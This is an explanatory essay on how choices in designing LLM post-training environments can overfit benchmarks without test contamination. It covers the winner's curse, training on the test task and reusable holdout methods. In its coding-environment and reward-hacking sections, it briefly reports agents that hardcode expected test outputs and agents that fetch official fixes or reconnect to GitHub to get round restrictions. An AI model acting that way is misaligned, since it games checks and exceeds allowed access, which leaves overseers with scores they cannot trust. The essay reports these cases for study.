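# Researcher degrees of freedom and hidden overfitting in the design of post-training environments

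## What is being asked, and what does building a training environment involve?

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training is everything after that, mainly supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Developers choose the tasks, the scoring and the training mix. They judge these choices largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and they usually know the benchmarks before training begins. Hidden overfitting occurs when these choices raise benchmark scores more than they raise the ability the scores are meant to measure, even though the training data contains no test questions. How often this happens, and how much of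 a reported gain it explains, is disputed.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, suggested why models that did so well on hard evaluations had, as he saw it, so little economic effect. His example was a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He said that pretraining uses all the data there is, so nobody had to select it, but RL requires people to choose what to train on. "There are so many degrees of freedom," he told Patel, in the environments that a company could produce. He thought that people who want good numbers on release day inadvertently take inspiration from the evaluations when they ask what training would help.

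Sutskever's account of the companies' environment teams is a hypothesis based on what he has heard. He introduced it with "From what I hear", said that the habit "could explain a lot", and offered no measurements. His explanation also depends on his claim that current models generalise poorly, because if a model carried what it learned in one kind of task over to all the others, it would matter little that the tasks resembled the tests. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but then has a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. A month later, Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, went further in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, writing that laboratory teams "inevitably" construct environments close to the benchmarks. He was also giving an insider's impression and didn't count how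 often this happens.

### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL environment consists of the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as files, tools or a simulated application. A task adds an instruction and a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, use the terms roughly this way but note that usage varies. Bug fixing belongs to the part of post-training that *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes as learning against a program, such as a unit test. Preference tuning instead uses a model trained to judge taste.

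In one step of RL the model makes several separate attempts at the same task. Each attempt may run to thousands of actions, and the grader scores it only when it is finished. The training program then compares each score with the average of the group:

advantage of attempt *i* = score of attempt *i* − average score of the group

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same task, though some methods also rescale this difference. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which documents a framework for training agents, gives the smallest example. Two attempts receive rewards of 1 and 0, so the average is 1/2 and the advantages are +1/2 and −1/2. If both attempts had succeeded, or both had failed, the advantages would be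 zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

The average can also be computed in different ways. The software may split a long attempt into several training samples. If the successful attempt becomes three samples and the failed one stays whole, the average is 3/4 over samples but 1/2 over attempts. Existing frameworks differ in which they use. The Agent Lightning team compared three combinations of such averaging rules on a coding model, which reached 35.0%, 33.1% and 38.2% on the validation tasks.

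### A coding environment from start to finish

Suppose a team wants its model to get better at repairing software. The team is hypothetical, but its choices resemble ones in published work.

It begins with source repositories, the project folders where programmers keep code and its history. It picks a small library that reads calendar files, because the history contains a bug report (yearly events on 29 February vanish), a programmer's fix, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. It could equally have picked larger projects, other languages, or bugs inserted automatically. Developers' choices vary widely. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 in twelve languages. Agent Lightning's coding tasks come from a dataset of bugs inserted into 128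 Python repositories.

The team must also decide how to word the task. The original report states only that birthdays disappear. The team can use that sentence unchanged, which trains the model to find out what is wrong, or rewrite it to name the faulty function and the expected behaviour, which trains the model to follow a specification. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a vague description may leave the agent struggling to solve the task in the way the grader expects. The KAT-Coder developers regenerate their task descriptions to make them more precise.

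The team also decides which tools the agent gets. The agent needs a command line, but web access and the project's history are optional, and both can reveal the answer. Agents in the Agent Lightning runs looked up the official fix in the history or downloaded the original source code, until the researchers hid the history and blocked most network traffic. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that tried to reconnect their local copy to GitHub, the site that hosts the originals. The team must also set a limit on time or steps. A tighter limit favours quick guesses over patient testing, and nobody can derive the right limit from first principles.

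The grader may run only the tests that the programmer's fix made pass, or the project's whole test suite, or it may add a model that reads the code for quality. A grader that is too strict can reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing problems, and found that 35.5% had tests so narrow that they rejected many working solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Strictness can also be a problem in training. Microsoft's developers wrote seventeen rules for a well-formed edit, but then concluded that penalising the lesser violations during RL might be too strict and harm the model (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026).

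A model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same result, so the team filters tasks by difficulty. Agent Lightning describes this step in unusual detail. Its developers removed tasks with more than 200 tests, ran the untrained model four times on each remaining task, and discarded those it solved every time. They kept about 5,000 tasks with mixed results and added 1,000 that the model had failed every time, so that the set would not become too easy. They could have defended eight runs per task, or 2,000 hard tasks, just as easily.

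The team adds the calendar task and thousands like it to the training data. It must then choose the data mix, which is how much of the training material is coding, mathematics, office work and conversation. Within coding, it must also set the share of each programming language. During training, the program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Someone has to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to release.

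A known benchmark can enter at every one of these points.

| Choice | Some defensible options | How a benchmark could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Source repositories | Famous or obscure projects; real or inserted bugs | The team looks for projects like those in the benchmark |
| Task wording | Original report or rewritten specification | It copies the benchmark's style |
| Tools | Command line alone, or with web and history | It supplies what the benchmark supplies |
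| Time limit | Minutes or hours | It extends the limit after seeing attempts time out on the benchmark |
| Grader strictness | Selected tests, all tests, added quality review | It keeps the version that gave the better score |
| Difficulty filter | Different numbers of trial runs and cut-offs | It compares small training runs by score |
| Share of the mix | More or less coding | It tries several mixes and keeps the best scorer |
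| Stopping point | Fixed in advance, or when progress slows | It stops when the score levels off |
| Checkpoint released | The last one, or the best on some test | It releases the highest scorer |

In the upper rows, the team mostly uses the benchmark as an example to imitate and doesn't need to run it. Further down, the team repeatedly checks its scores on the benchmark. Even three options at each of the nine points would allow 3⁹ = 19,683 different recipes.

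Teams differ widely in how they select checkpoints. Microsoft's team tested a checkpoint from every 100 training steps on 19 hand-picked cases, and in later stages tested more checkpoints around a promising one, for instance every tenth step between 350 and 450. The checkpoints that did well went through four larger offline tests, staff trials and randomised experiments with users. The team states that it did not adjust its significance levels for the number of candidates. However, each experiment used a new random sample of users, so a checkpoint that merely suited the 19 cases would have had to perform well again with those users.

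*Agent Lightning v1.0* reports its best validation result at step 128 and its SWE-bench Verified result, 56.4%, at step 208, but doesn't explain why the steps differ. In *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of agents that work in a command-line terminal, the researchers used separate validation tasks to pick each checkpoint and kept the benchmark for the final report. Those validation tasks are a development evaluation, which developers consult while building. The benchmark is closer to an unseen evaluation, which developers hold back until their choices are final.

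The separation matters because small tests are noisy. Verma mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that measuring a checkpoint's gain on the same items used to select it can overstate the gain. Its mathematical experiments did not settle whether selecting a checkpoint was better than keeping the last one.

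### Degrees of freedom and forking paths

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology, which encountered this problem earlier. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced it for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more observations or which ones to exclude. In its simulated experiments, no effect existed, so a test at the usual 5% threshold should have given a false positive one time in twenty. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group after a non-significant first result raised it to 7.7%, flexible use of the participants' gender in the analysis to 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions to 12.6%. When all four freedoms were combined, 60.7% of 15,000 simulated samples gave a false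 positive.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students. Going by dates of birth, and after adjusting for their fathers' ages, students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's age, yet the students were real and the statistical methods legitimate. They blamed the ambiguity of such decisions and the researcher's wish for a significant result, rather than malice.

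Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still be misled. Write *y* for the data, φ for the choices that define an analysis, and *T*(*y*; φ) for its result. A researcher who fixes φ in advance avoids the problem. One who computes *T* for many values of φ and reports the best is fishing. Gelman and Loken studied a case in between, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), where the researcher performs a single analysis whose details depend on the data. In their example, a theory predicts that Democrats and Republicans will perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its wording concerns health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the researcher can say that women are more sensitive to context. Either analysis would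 have looked reasonable, and the researcher needs to run only one. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, mapping the decisions in 207 analyses they made of one dataset, alongside those of 31 human teams.

The calendar team's recipe can also depend on the particular questions in a benchmark, even if the team never compares two recipes. For example, before building anything, it might look at how its existing model fails on the benchmark and see that many attempts run out of time. It would then give its new tasks a longer time limit and train one model. If the failures had clustered around vague bug reports, it would have worked on the wording instead.

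The parallel is imperfect because Simmons and colleagues simulated data with no real effects, whereas post-training usually does improve a model, and the doubt is about how much. Gelman and Loken wrote that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where real differences and samples are large and measurement errors are small. For a model that solves half of 500 independent questions, the standard error of the score is about 2.2 percentage points, so a lucky choice can easily produce a one-point lead but will rarely produce a twenty-point lead.

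### Hidden overfitting and its neighbours

A score can overstate a model's ability in at least two ways. One is adaptive overfitting, where the score benefits from luck with particular questions. This gain disappears on fresh questions of the same kind. If a team tests twenty checkpoints on the same 500 questions and releases the best one, part of that checkpoint's lead will probably not recur on another 500. Another is training on the test task, which means preparing a model for a test's kind of task and format without using its questions. This gain persists on fresh questions of the same kind, and it can be large.

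*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports a much larger gain on a benchmark that resembles the training tasks than on other benchmarks. The researchers excluded repositories that appear in established coding benchmarks, and built environments in which an agent writes a whole project from a specification. They then fine-tuned a model on 10,947 recorded runs by a stronger model, using supervised training rather than RL. The score rose by 22.6 percentage points on NL2Repo-Bench, which sets the same kind of task, and by 1.3 to 6.8 points on four other benchmarks of coding and terminal work. The model may well have become that much better at writing projects from specifications, and the larger figure would be misleading only if it were taken as the gain in programming generally.

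Contamination means that test items or their answers appear in the training data. OpenAI documented it for SWE-bench Verified, where its model GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact reference fix for one task from a short snippet of the task's description. Hidden overfitting can occur without such a leak, so searching the training data for test items will not detect it.

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score from the grader without doing what the task intended. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, describes a coding agent whose grader checks only whether the tests pass. The agent writes the expected outputs directly into the code, passes every test, and fails on the first real input. Patel suggested to Sutskever that the real reward hackers are researchers who focus too much on the evaluations. The comparison is partly apt, but the two problems need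 different remedies. A better grader would stop this agent, but it would not stop a team from choosing its data mix by a familiar benchmark.

A developer who deliberately games a benchmark knows that the score does not describe the product. For example, the developer's service might recognise benchmark questions and quietly send them to a more expensive model than customers get. Simmons and colleagues treat wilful deception as an unusual case that their proposed disclosure rules would not help against. The calendar team, by contrast, could publish every choice they made and defend each one honestly, and their benchmark score could still overstate what the model can do.

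## How can training choices overfit a test whose questions were never trained on?

Developers can fit a model to a benchmark even if they keep all of its questions out of the training data. Seeing the benchmark's scores can lead to adaptive overfitting, and knowing the format and subjects of its questions can lead to training on the test task. One decision can have both effects, but the effects differ in size and in whom they mislead.

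### Keeping the luckiest version

Suppose the team that trains a model to repair software has 20 versions of it, trained with different time limits and data mixes, and that none of these choices matters. Every version would solve 60% of all bug reports of the kind the benchmark contains. The benchmark holds only 500 of them, so by chance one version solves 312 and another 289. The team can't see that the versions are equal, so it keeps the one with the highest score and starts the next round of training from it. It also reports that score, which is above 60% only because of luck.

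The amount of luck depends on the size of the test. For a model with true accuracy *p* and a test of *n* independent questions, the typical distance between the score and *p* is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 500 this is √(0.24/500) = 0.0219, or about 2.2 percentage points. A version that the team picked before testing is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, so its score is right on average. The highest of *k* scores is too high on average. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, use the usual name for this bias, which applies to the best of any set of noisy candidates, from medical treatments to machine-learning models. If the *k* versions are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal,

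expected overstatement = standard error × κ(*k*)

where κ(*k*) is the average value of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws κ is 1.87, so the best of the 20 versions scores about 4.1 points too high. The team would report 64% for a model that solves 60%.

Eight yes-or-no choices produce 2⁸ = 256 possible versions, and the highest of their scores is about 6 points too high. A team that cannot train all 256 might try the eight changes one at a time, keeping each only if the score rises. It would then test nine versions, including the original, and end with the highest score, which is still about 3.3 points too high.

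| Equally good versions compared | κ | Overstatement, 500 questions at 60% | Overstatement, 30 questions at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 5 points |
| 9 | 1.49 | 3.3 points | 12 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.1 points | 16 points |
| 256 | 2.83 | 6.2 points | 24 points |

The last column shows how much worse a small test is. With 30 questions and a true accuracy of 30%, the standard error is 8.4 points. The best of 20 versions gets nearly 14 questions right, when nine would be typical, so the team reports about 46%.

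AIME'24, a popular test of mathematical reasoning, has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this and two other mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the most variation on the smallest tests, and recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but every run uses the same 30 problems, so a version that happens to suit those problems keeps that advantage.

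### When some choices do help

The arithmetic so far assumes that no choice matters. Usually some do, and then picking the winner brings a real gain along with the luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the versions' true accuracies and *e* the standard error of the test. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the average version is

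real share = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

On the 500-question test, *e* is 2.2 points. If the versions' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 leads the average version by 4.5 points, of which only 0.8 is real. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it leads by 10.2 points, of which 8.6 are real. The measured lead is therefore mostly real when a team chooses between substantially different recipes, but mostly luck when it makes small changes to a finished one. The equation assumes that effects are normally distributed and that the test questions played no part in earlier decisions. The second assumption rarely holds for long during development.

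Hu and Tang also measured the effect of repeatedly reusing the same questions. They had Qwen models, which are openly available language models, rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. In the main study, whose design they set down in advance, the model saw examples of its failures only from a separate pool, so the selection questions could affect only which rewrite was kept. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

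In a further experiment, a newer model started from an instruction that already worked well. When 16 questions were used to select the prompt, accuracy appeared to rise by 12.5 points on one classification task and 14.1 on another, but accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Because these experiments changed only prompts, not model weights, they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in post-training. However, teams perform the same selection step when they choose between checkpoints.

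Many changes can be accepted by luck without greatly inflating the total measured gain. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, and evaluated them on the same 2,000 items for all 200 rounds. When the system took the highest-scoring change in each round, nearly 20% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Yet the finished programs were 7.0 points better on unseen data, and the gain measured on the reused items was only 0.4 points higher than that. The overstatement was small because the test was fairly large and there were real improvements to find.

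Sun and colleagues distinguish two problems. The first is that the best candidate in a round may owe part of its score to luck. The second arises only when a team reuses the same test items. The team then designs later candidates in response to earlier results, so those candidates are no longer independent of the test. The calendar team would have this second problem if it designed its next twenty versions around whatever had worked on the 500 questions.

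*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much picking the highest scorer inflates the top score on a public leaderboard of language models. The study used 173 entries on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where two leaders were tied at 79.2%. The researchers ranked the entries on random samples of the tasks and measured how far each sample's winner exceeded its own score on the full set. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high. The formula for equally good models with independent errors would have given about 4.9 points. It doesn't fit this leaderboard because most entries were clearly weaker than the leaders and because models tend to fail on the same tasks. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), this similarity limits the overfitting caused by reusing a test.

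Even an overstatement of 0.9 points matters at the top of a leaderboard. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues estimated overstatements of 3.1 and 3.9 points on two tests with only 50 tasks each. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

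The estimate covers only the luck in ranking finished entries. It excludes any gain developers made earlier by choosing among their own versions on the same 500 tasks, so the full effect of selection on a leader's score could be larger.

### Moving the training towards the test

Now suppose the calendar team never compares versions. It reads a few dozen benchmark tasks and notices that nearly all of them are bug reports from Python libraries, that a correct fix rarely changes more than two files, and that hidden tests determine the outcome. It collects 5,000 other bug reports of this sort, words them in the benchmark's style, supplies the same tools, grades the fixes in the same way, and trains one model on them.

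The model learns something about repairing software. It also learns a good deal about this particular exercise: where in a library such faults usually lie, how much to change, and when to stop and submit. Imagine these results:

| Evaluation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The known benchmark | 40% | 55% |
| Fresh bug reports, collected and graded in the same way | 40% | 55% |
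| Faults in a running web service, with no test suite, where an engineer judges the diagnosis | 40% | 41% |

The first row reflects a real improvement at short Python repairs rather than luck with the benchmark's questions, because the model improved just as much on questions that nobody had seen. It hardly improved on the last row, which also requires working out why a program misbehaves, the skill the benchmark is supposed to represent.

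In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave that name to practices that use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. Some are explicit, such as adding question-and-answer templates to the pretraining data. The paper also includes an implicit form, in which developers try several data mixes and keep the one with the best benchmark results. A mix with more material like the test will tend to score higher, so the team will tend to keep it even if nobody has read a benchmark question.

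This implicit form is where the two effects meet. If the team compares 20 data mixes on the 500 questions, the winner has probably been lucky with those questions, and it probably also contains more short Python repairs than the others. The part of its lead that the breeders' equation counts as real is real only for this kind of question. The rise in a known score therefore has three components:

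gain on the known test = luck with its questions + gain confined to its kind of task + gain in the wider ability

In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparisons, the middle component accounted for most of the lead that newer models had over older ones trained with the same computing power.

### Telling the effects apart

Two more measurements can separate the components, one on fresh questions of the same kind and one on differently built tasks that need the same skill.

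| | Gain also appears on different tasks needing the same skill | Little or no gain on different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain persists on fresh questions of the same kind | Real gain in the wider ability | Training on the test task |
| Gain disappears on fresh questions of the same kind | None of the three predicts this; the samples may be too small, or the fresh questions unlike the old ones | Adaptive overfitting |

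Most real gains will have more than one cause. If a score rises by 15 points on the known test, 11 on fresh questions and 5 on different tasks, the simplest reading is that 4 points came from luck, 6 from improvement limited to that kind of task, and 5 from wider ability. This subtraction assumes that a given improvement in ability would raise all three scores equally, which is at best roughly true when the tests differ in difficulty.

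Comparable fresh questions are harder to obtain than the table suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two image-recognition tests by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They divided the difference between a model's results on the old and new tests into an adaptivity gap (the effect of fitting the old test), a distribution gap (the effect of slightly different items) and ordinary sampling error. They noted that, for a single model, it is unclear how to separate the first two. A lower score on the new questions may mean only that they are harder. It is safer to test the model on both sets before and after the training choices and compare the gains, because harder questions will usually lower both the before and after scores.

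Measurements on questions not used for selection also have sampling error. When Hu and Tang checked their loops' progress on 64 such questions, the average bias disappeared, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. They calculated that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

Choosing the "different tasks" requires judgement. Someone could object that diagnosing a live web service requires reading logs, which the Python benchmark was never meant to test, and that the invented model's 1-point gain on the service task proves nothing about its ability to find faults. Whether this objection holds depends on what the developer says the score means. The web service is a reasonable test of a claim about software engineering, but it is irrelevant if the claim is only about repairing Python libraries.

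Schools offer an older example of the same pattern. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large American school district that published each school's results on a commercial test it had adopted four years earlier. Some pupils took a parallel form of this test, with new questions in the same style, and their results were within one month of schooling of the official ones. Another 840 pupils took the test that the district had used before the switch, which was also a standard multiple-choice test. In mathematics, the median school scored about six months of schooling lower on the older test than on the official one, and about four months lower than the district's schools had scored in the last year that the older test was official.

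A lack of motivation does not seem to explain the poor results. Nothing depended on the researchers' tests or the parallel form, yet pupils did as well on the parallel form as on the official test. Their mathematics scores held up on fresh questions of the same kind but fell on a different test of the same subject, which puts these results in the upper right-hand cell of the table. The reading results were less clear, because the median school scored about the same on both tests in the year of the study. Koretz and colleagues concluded that schools had prepared pupils in ways that raised scores on the official test substantially more than their knowledge of the subject.

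### When preparing for the test is legitimate

Practice at a kind of task, unlike luck with 500 particular bug reports, often helps customers, because post-training is meant to make a model good at what its users need. If a developer's customers mostly send bug reports from Python libraries, the developer ought to train on such reports, and a benchmark made of them measures the product fairly directly. Avoiding everything that resembles the benchmark would make the product worse.

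Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that training on the test task is "not a malpractice", unlike training on the test's own questions. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics, which were held in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do so instead of forbidding it. The results were a sound record of who ran fastest in Mexico City, but a poorer guide to who would have won at sea level unless one also knew where each runner had trained.

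The invented model's 55% can be read in the same way, as an accurate figure for short Python repairs. Customers who need those repairs get the full 15-point improvement, while customers who want help with a failing web service get one point. The score also misleads anyone who uses it to rank developers by general skill. A rival's model, trained on a broader range of software work, might score 50% on the benchmark and 48% on the web service. It would rank below the calendar team's model despite being seven points better at diagnosing the service.

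## How often can one test be consulted before its scores mislead?

If a team specifies 20 versions of a model before testing any of them, the best score will tend to overstate that version's performance by a small, predictable amount. The overstatement can be much larger if the team uses some scores to decide what to build next. Computer scientists have studied this kind of reuse since 2014 under the name adaptive data analysis. They found that, in the worst case, exact scores on a test of *n* items can become badly misleading after the test has been consulted about *n* times, while adding suitable noise to the scores can raise that limit to about *n*². These figures describe how the limit grows with the size of the test, not how many times a particular benchmark can be used safely.

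### Questions fixed in advance and questions that build on answers

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) treats the problem as an exchange between an analyst and a program that holds *n* hidden items. The items are a random sample from a larger population, such as 500 bug reports out of all those of a certain kind. The analyst asks *k* questions about them, and each question may depend on earlier answers. On a benchmark, a question is a model and the answer is its score, which should be close to the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over the whole population. Researchers call the program a mechanism, and the simplest one returns the exact score on the *n* items, as most benchmarks do.

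If the analyst fixes all *k* questions in advance, a standard inequality limits the risk of a misleading score:

probability that any of the *k* scores is wrong by more than ε ≤ 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

Extra questions widen the margin of error only slightly, because doubling *k* only doubles a quantity that shrinks exponentially with *n*. On a test of 1,000 items, the inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that a single score lies within 4.3 percentage points of the truth. For 1,000 scores at once, the margin is 7.3 points, and for a million it is 9.4. The margin grows like √((log *k*)/*n*).

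The inequality no longer applies once a question depends on earlier answers, because those answers contain information about the particular items in the test. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024), the error can grow like √(*k*/*n*) when scores are exact and questions are adaptive, even if the analyst adapts only once, after seeing a batch of answers. To keep the error constant, the test must then grow in proportion to *k* instead of log *k*.

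### An attack by majority vote

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to produce an error of this size. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items with hidden answers. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing a coin and submits them all. Each sheet also includes answers to other items that might be used later. If a sheet scores below 50%, the attacker reverses every answer on it, so 480 right answers become 520. The attacker then submits one last sheet, which gives each item the answer that most of the 100 sheets now give.

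The last sheet's score follows in four steps.

1. The number of right answers on a random sheet has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼) = 15.8.
2. A normal variable lies on average √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations from its mean, which here is 12.6 items. After the reversals, the average sheet therefore has 512.6 right answers, and it is right on any given item with probability 0.5126.
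3. On each item, the 100 sheets cast an average of 51.26 right votes, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ¼) = 5.
4. The right answer wins the vote with probability Φ(1.26/5) ≈ 0.60, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The last sheet scores about 60% on the test and 50% on fresh items, because the attacker chose the reversals using only the old ones. As long as *k* is much smaller than *n*, the excess over chance is about √(*k*/*n*)/π. Voting does far more damage than keeping the luckiest sheet:

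| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Either one on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The attacker could have written the 100 sheets before the test opened. Only the last submission depends on any score.

Blum and Hardt discard the sheets that score below chance instead of reversing them. Discarding them would give about 57% in this example. They tried the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The leaderboard score kept improving while performance on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. They modelled the leaderboard on Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions and rounded its scores to five decimal places. Such fine rounding doesn't prevent the attack, which works despite any error in the scores up to about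 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

Tests with more than two possible answers per item are harder to attack. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman and Hardt (2019) proved that after *k* scores on a test of *n* items with *m* possible answers each, the worst overstatement is at most of order the larger of √(*k*/(*mn*)) and *k*/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

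An honest analyst can get a misleading test score by combining lucky guesses. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their analyst had 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, which were kept aside for checking. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not tiny in either. The 500 kept attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set then voted on the label. No classifier can do better than 50% on new records of this kind, but this one scored over 63% on both sets. The analyst had already used the holdout set to choose attributes, so the holdout score was not an independent check of the combination.

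### A holdout set that survives reuse

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can examine the training set freely. For each model the analyst submits, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by no more than a threshold *T*, adjusted by a little random noise, it reports the training score.
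3. Otherwise it reports the holdout score plus random noise, redraws part of the threshold's noise, and deducts one from a budget *B*.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose *T* is 4 points. If a model scores 70% in training and 69% on the holdout set, the answer will almost always be 70%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If a model scores 80% in training and 70% on the holdout set, the answer will be near 70%, and the analyst loses one unit of budget.

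The noise provides differential privacy, which Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* as a form of stability in which no single item can have much influence on the result. An analyst who can't tell how individual items affected the answers can't fit a model to those items. If each answer is stable, the whole series is stable too, though less so, even when the analyst bases each question on earlier answers.

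The guarantee covers *m* questions, a tolerated error τ and a probability of failure β. Until the budget runs out, all answers are within τ of the truth with probability at least 1 − β, provided that

*n* ≥ constant × ln(*m*/β)/τ² × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}

The factor ln(*m*/β)/τ² is roughly the sample size that *m* questions would need even if they were all fixed in advance. The rest depends on *B*, the number of times the algorithm may detect overfitting. The number of questions an analyst can ask therefore grows exponentially with *n*, as long as *B* grows more slowly than *n*².

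The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. With 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, a budget of ten and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a holdout set of about 69 million items. Dwork and colleagues write that they did not intend the proof's settings to be used directly, and they used looser ones in their simulation. In that simulation, with 10,000 holdout records and a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to noise. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

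Thresholdout would need some adjustment for post-training. A model may score differently on its training tasks and on the benchmark simply because the tasks are different, and such differences would soon exhaust the budget. However, the guarantee holds for any source of the first estimate. A team could, for example, get that estimate from its own held-back bug reports and consult the benchmark only to check it.

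### Reporting only clear improvements

A leaderboard can avoid much of the problem because it needs to show only the best result so far. Blum and Hardt based their algorithm, the Ladder, on this weaker requirement. In terms of accuracy, with a step size η, it works as follows:

1. The leaderboard displays a score *R*.
2. When a new submission arrives, the algorithm computes its score *S* on the hidden items.
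3. If *S* is greater than *R* + η, it displays *S*, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise it goes on displaying *R*.

With a step of 2 points and a displayed score of 60%, a submission that scores 61.3% changes nothing, while one that scores 62.6% raises the display to 62%. With high probability, and for a suitable step size, the display stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far:

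error ≤ constant × (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

The proof counts the possible histories of the leaderboard. The displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, so a list of the rises and when they happened, which takes about (1/η) × log(*k*/η) bits, describes everything the analyst has learned. The analyst's strategy can therefore lead to only a limited number of different submissions, and the inequality for questions fixed in advance can cover all of them at once. A smaller step makes the display finer but allows more histories, and balancing these effects gives the exponent of 1/3. Even with submissions fixed in advance, no method can reduce the error below order √(log *k*/*n*). Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error is of order *n*^(−2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors.

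The majority-vote attack achieves little against the Ladder. The *t*-th random sheet sets a new record with probability 1/*t*, so even if η were zero, the attacker would have only about five record-setting sheets to combine instead of all 100.

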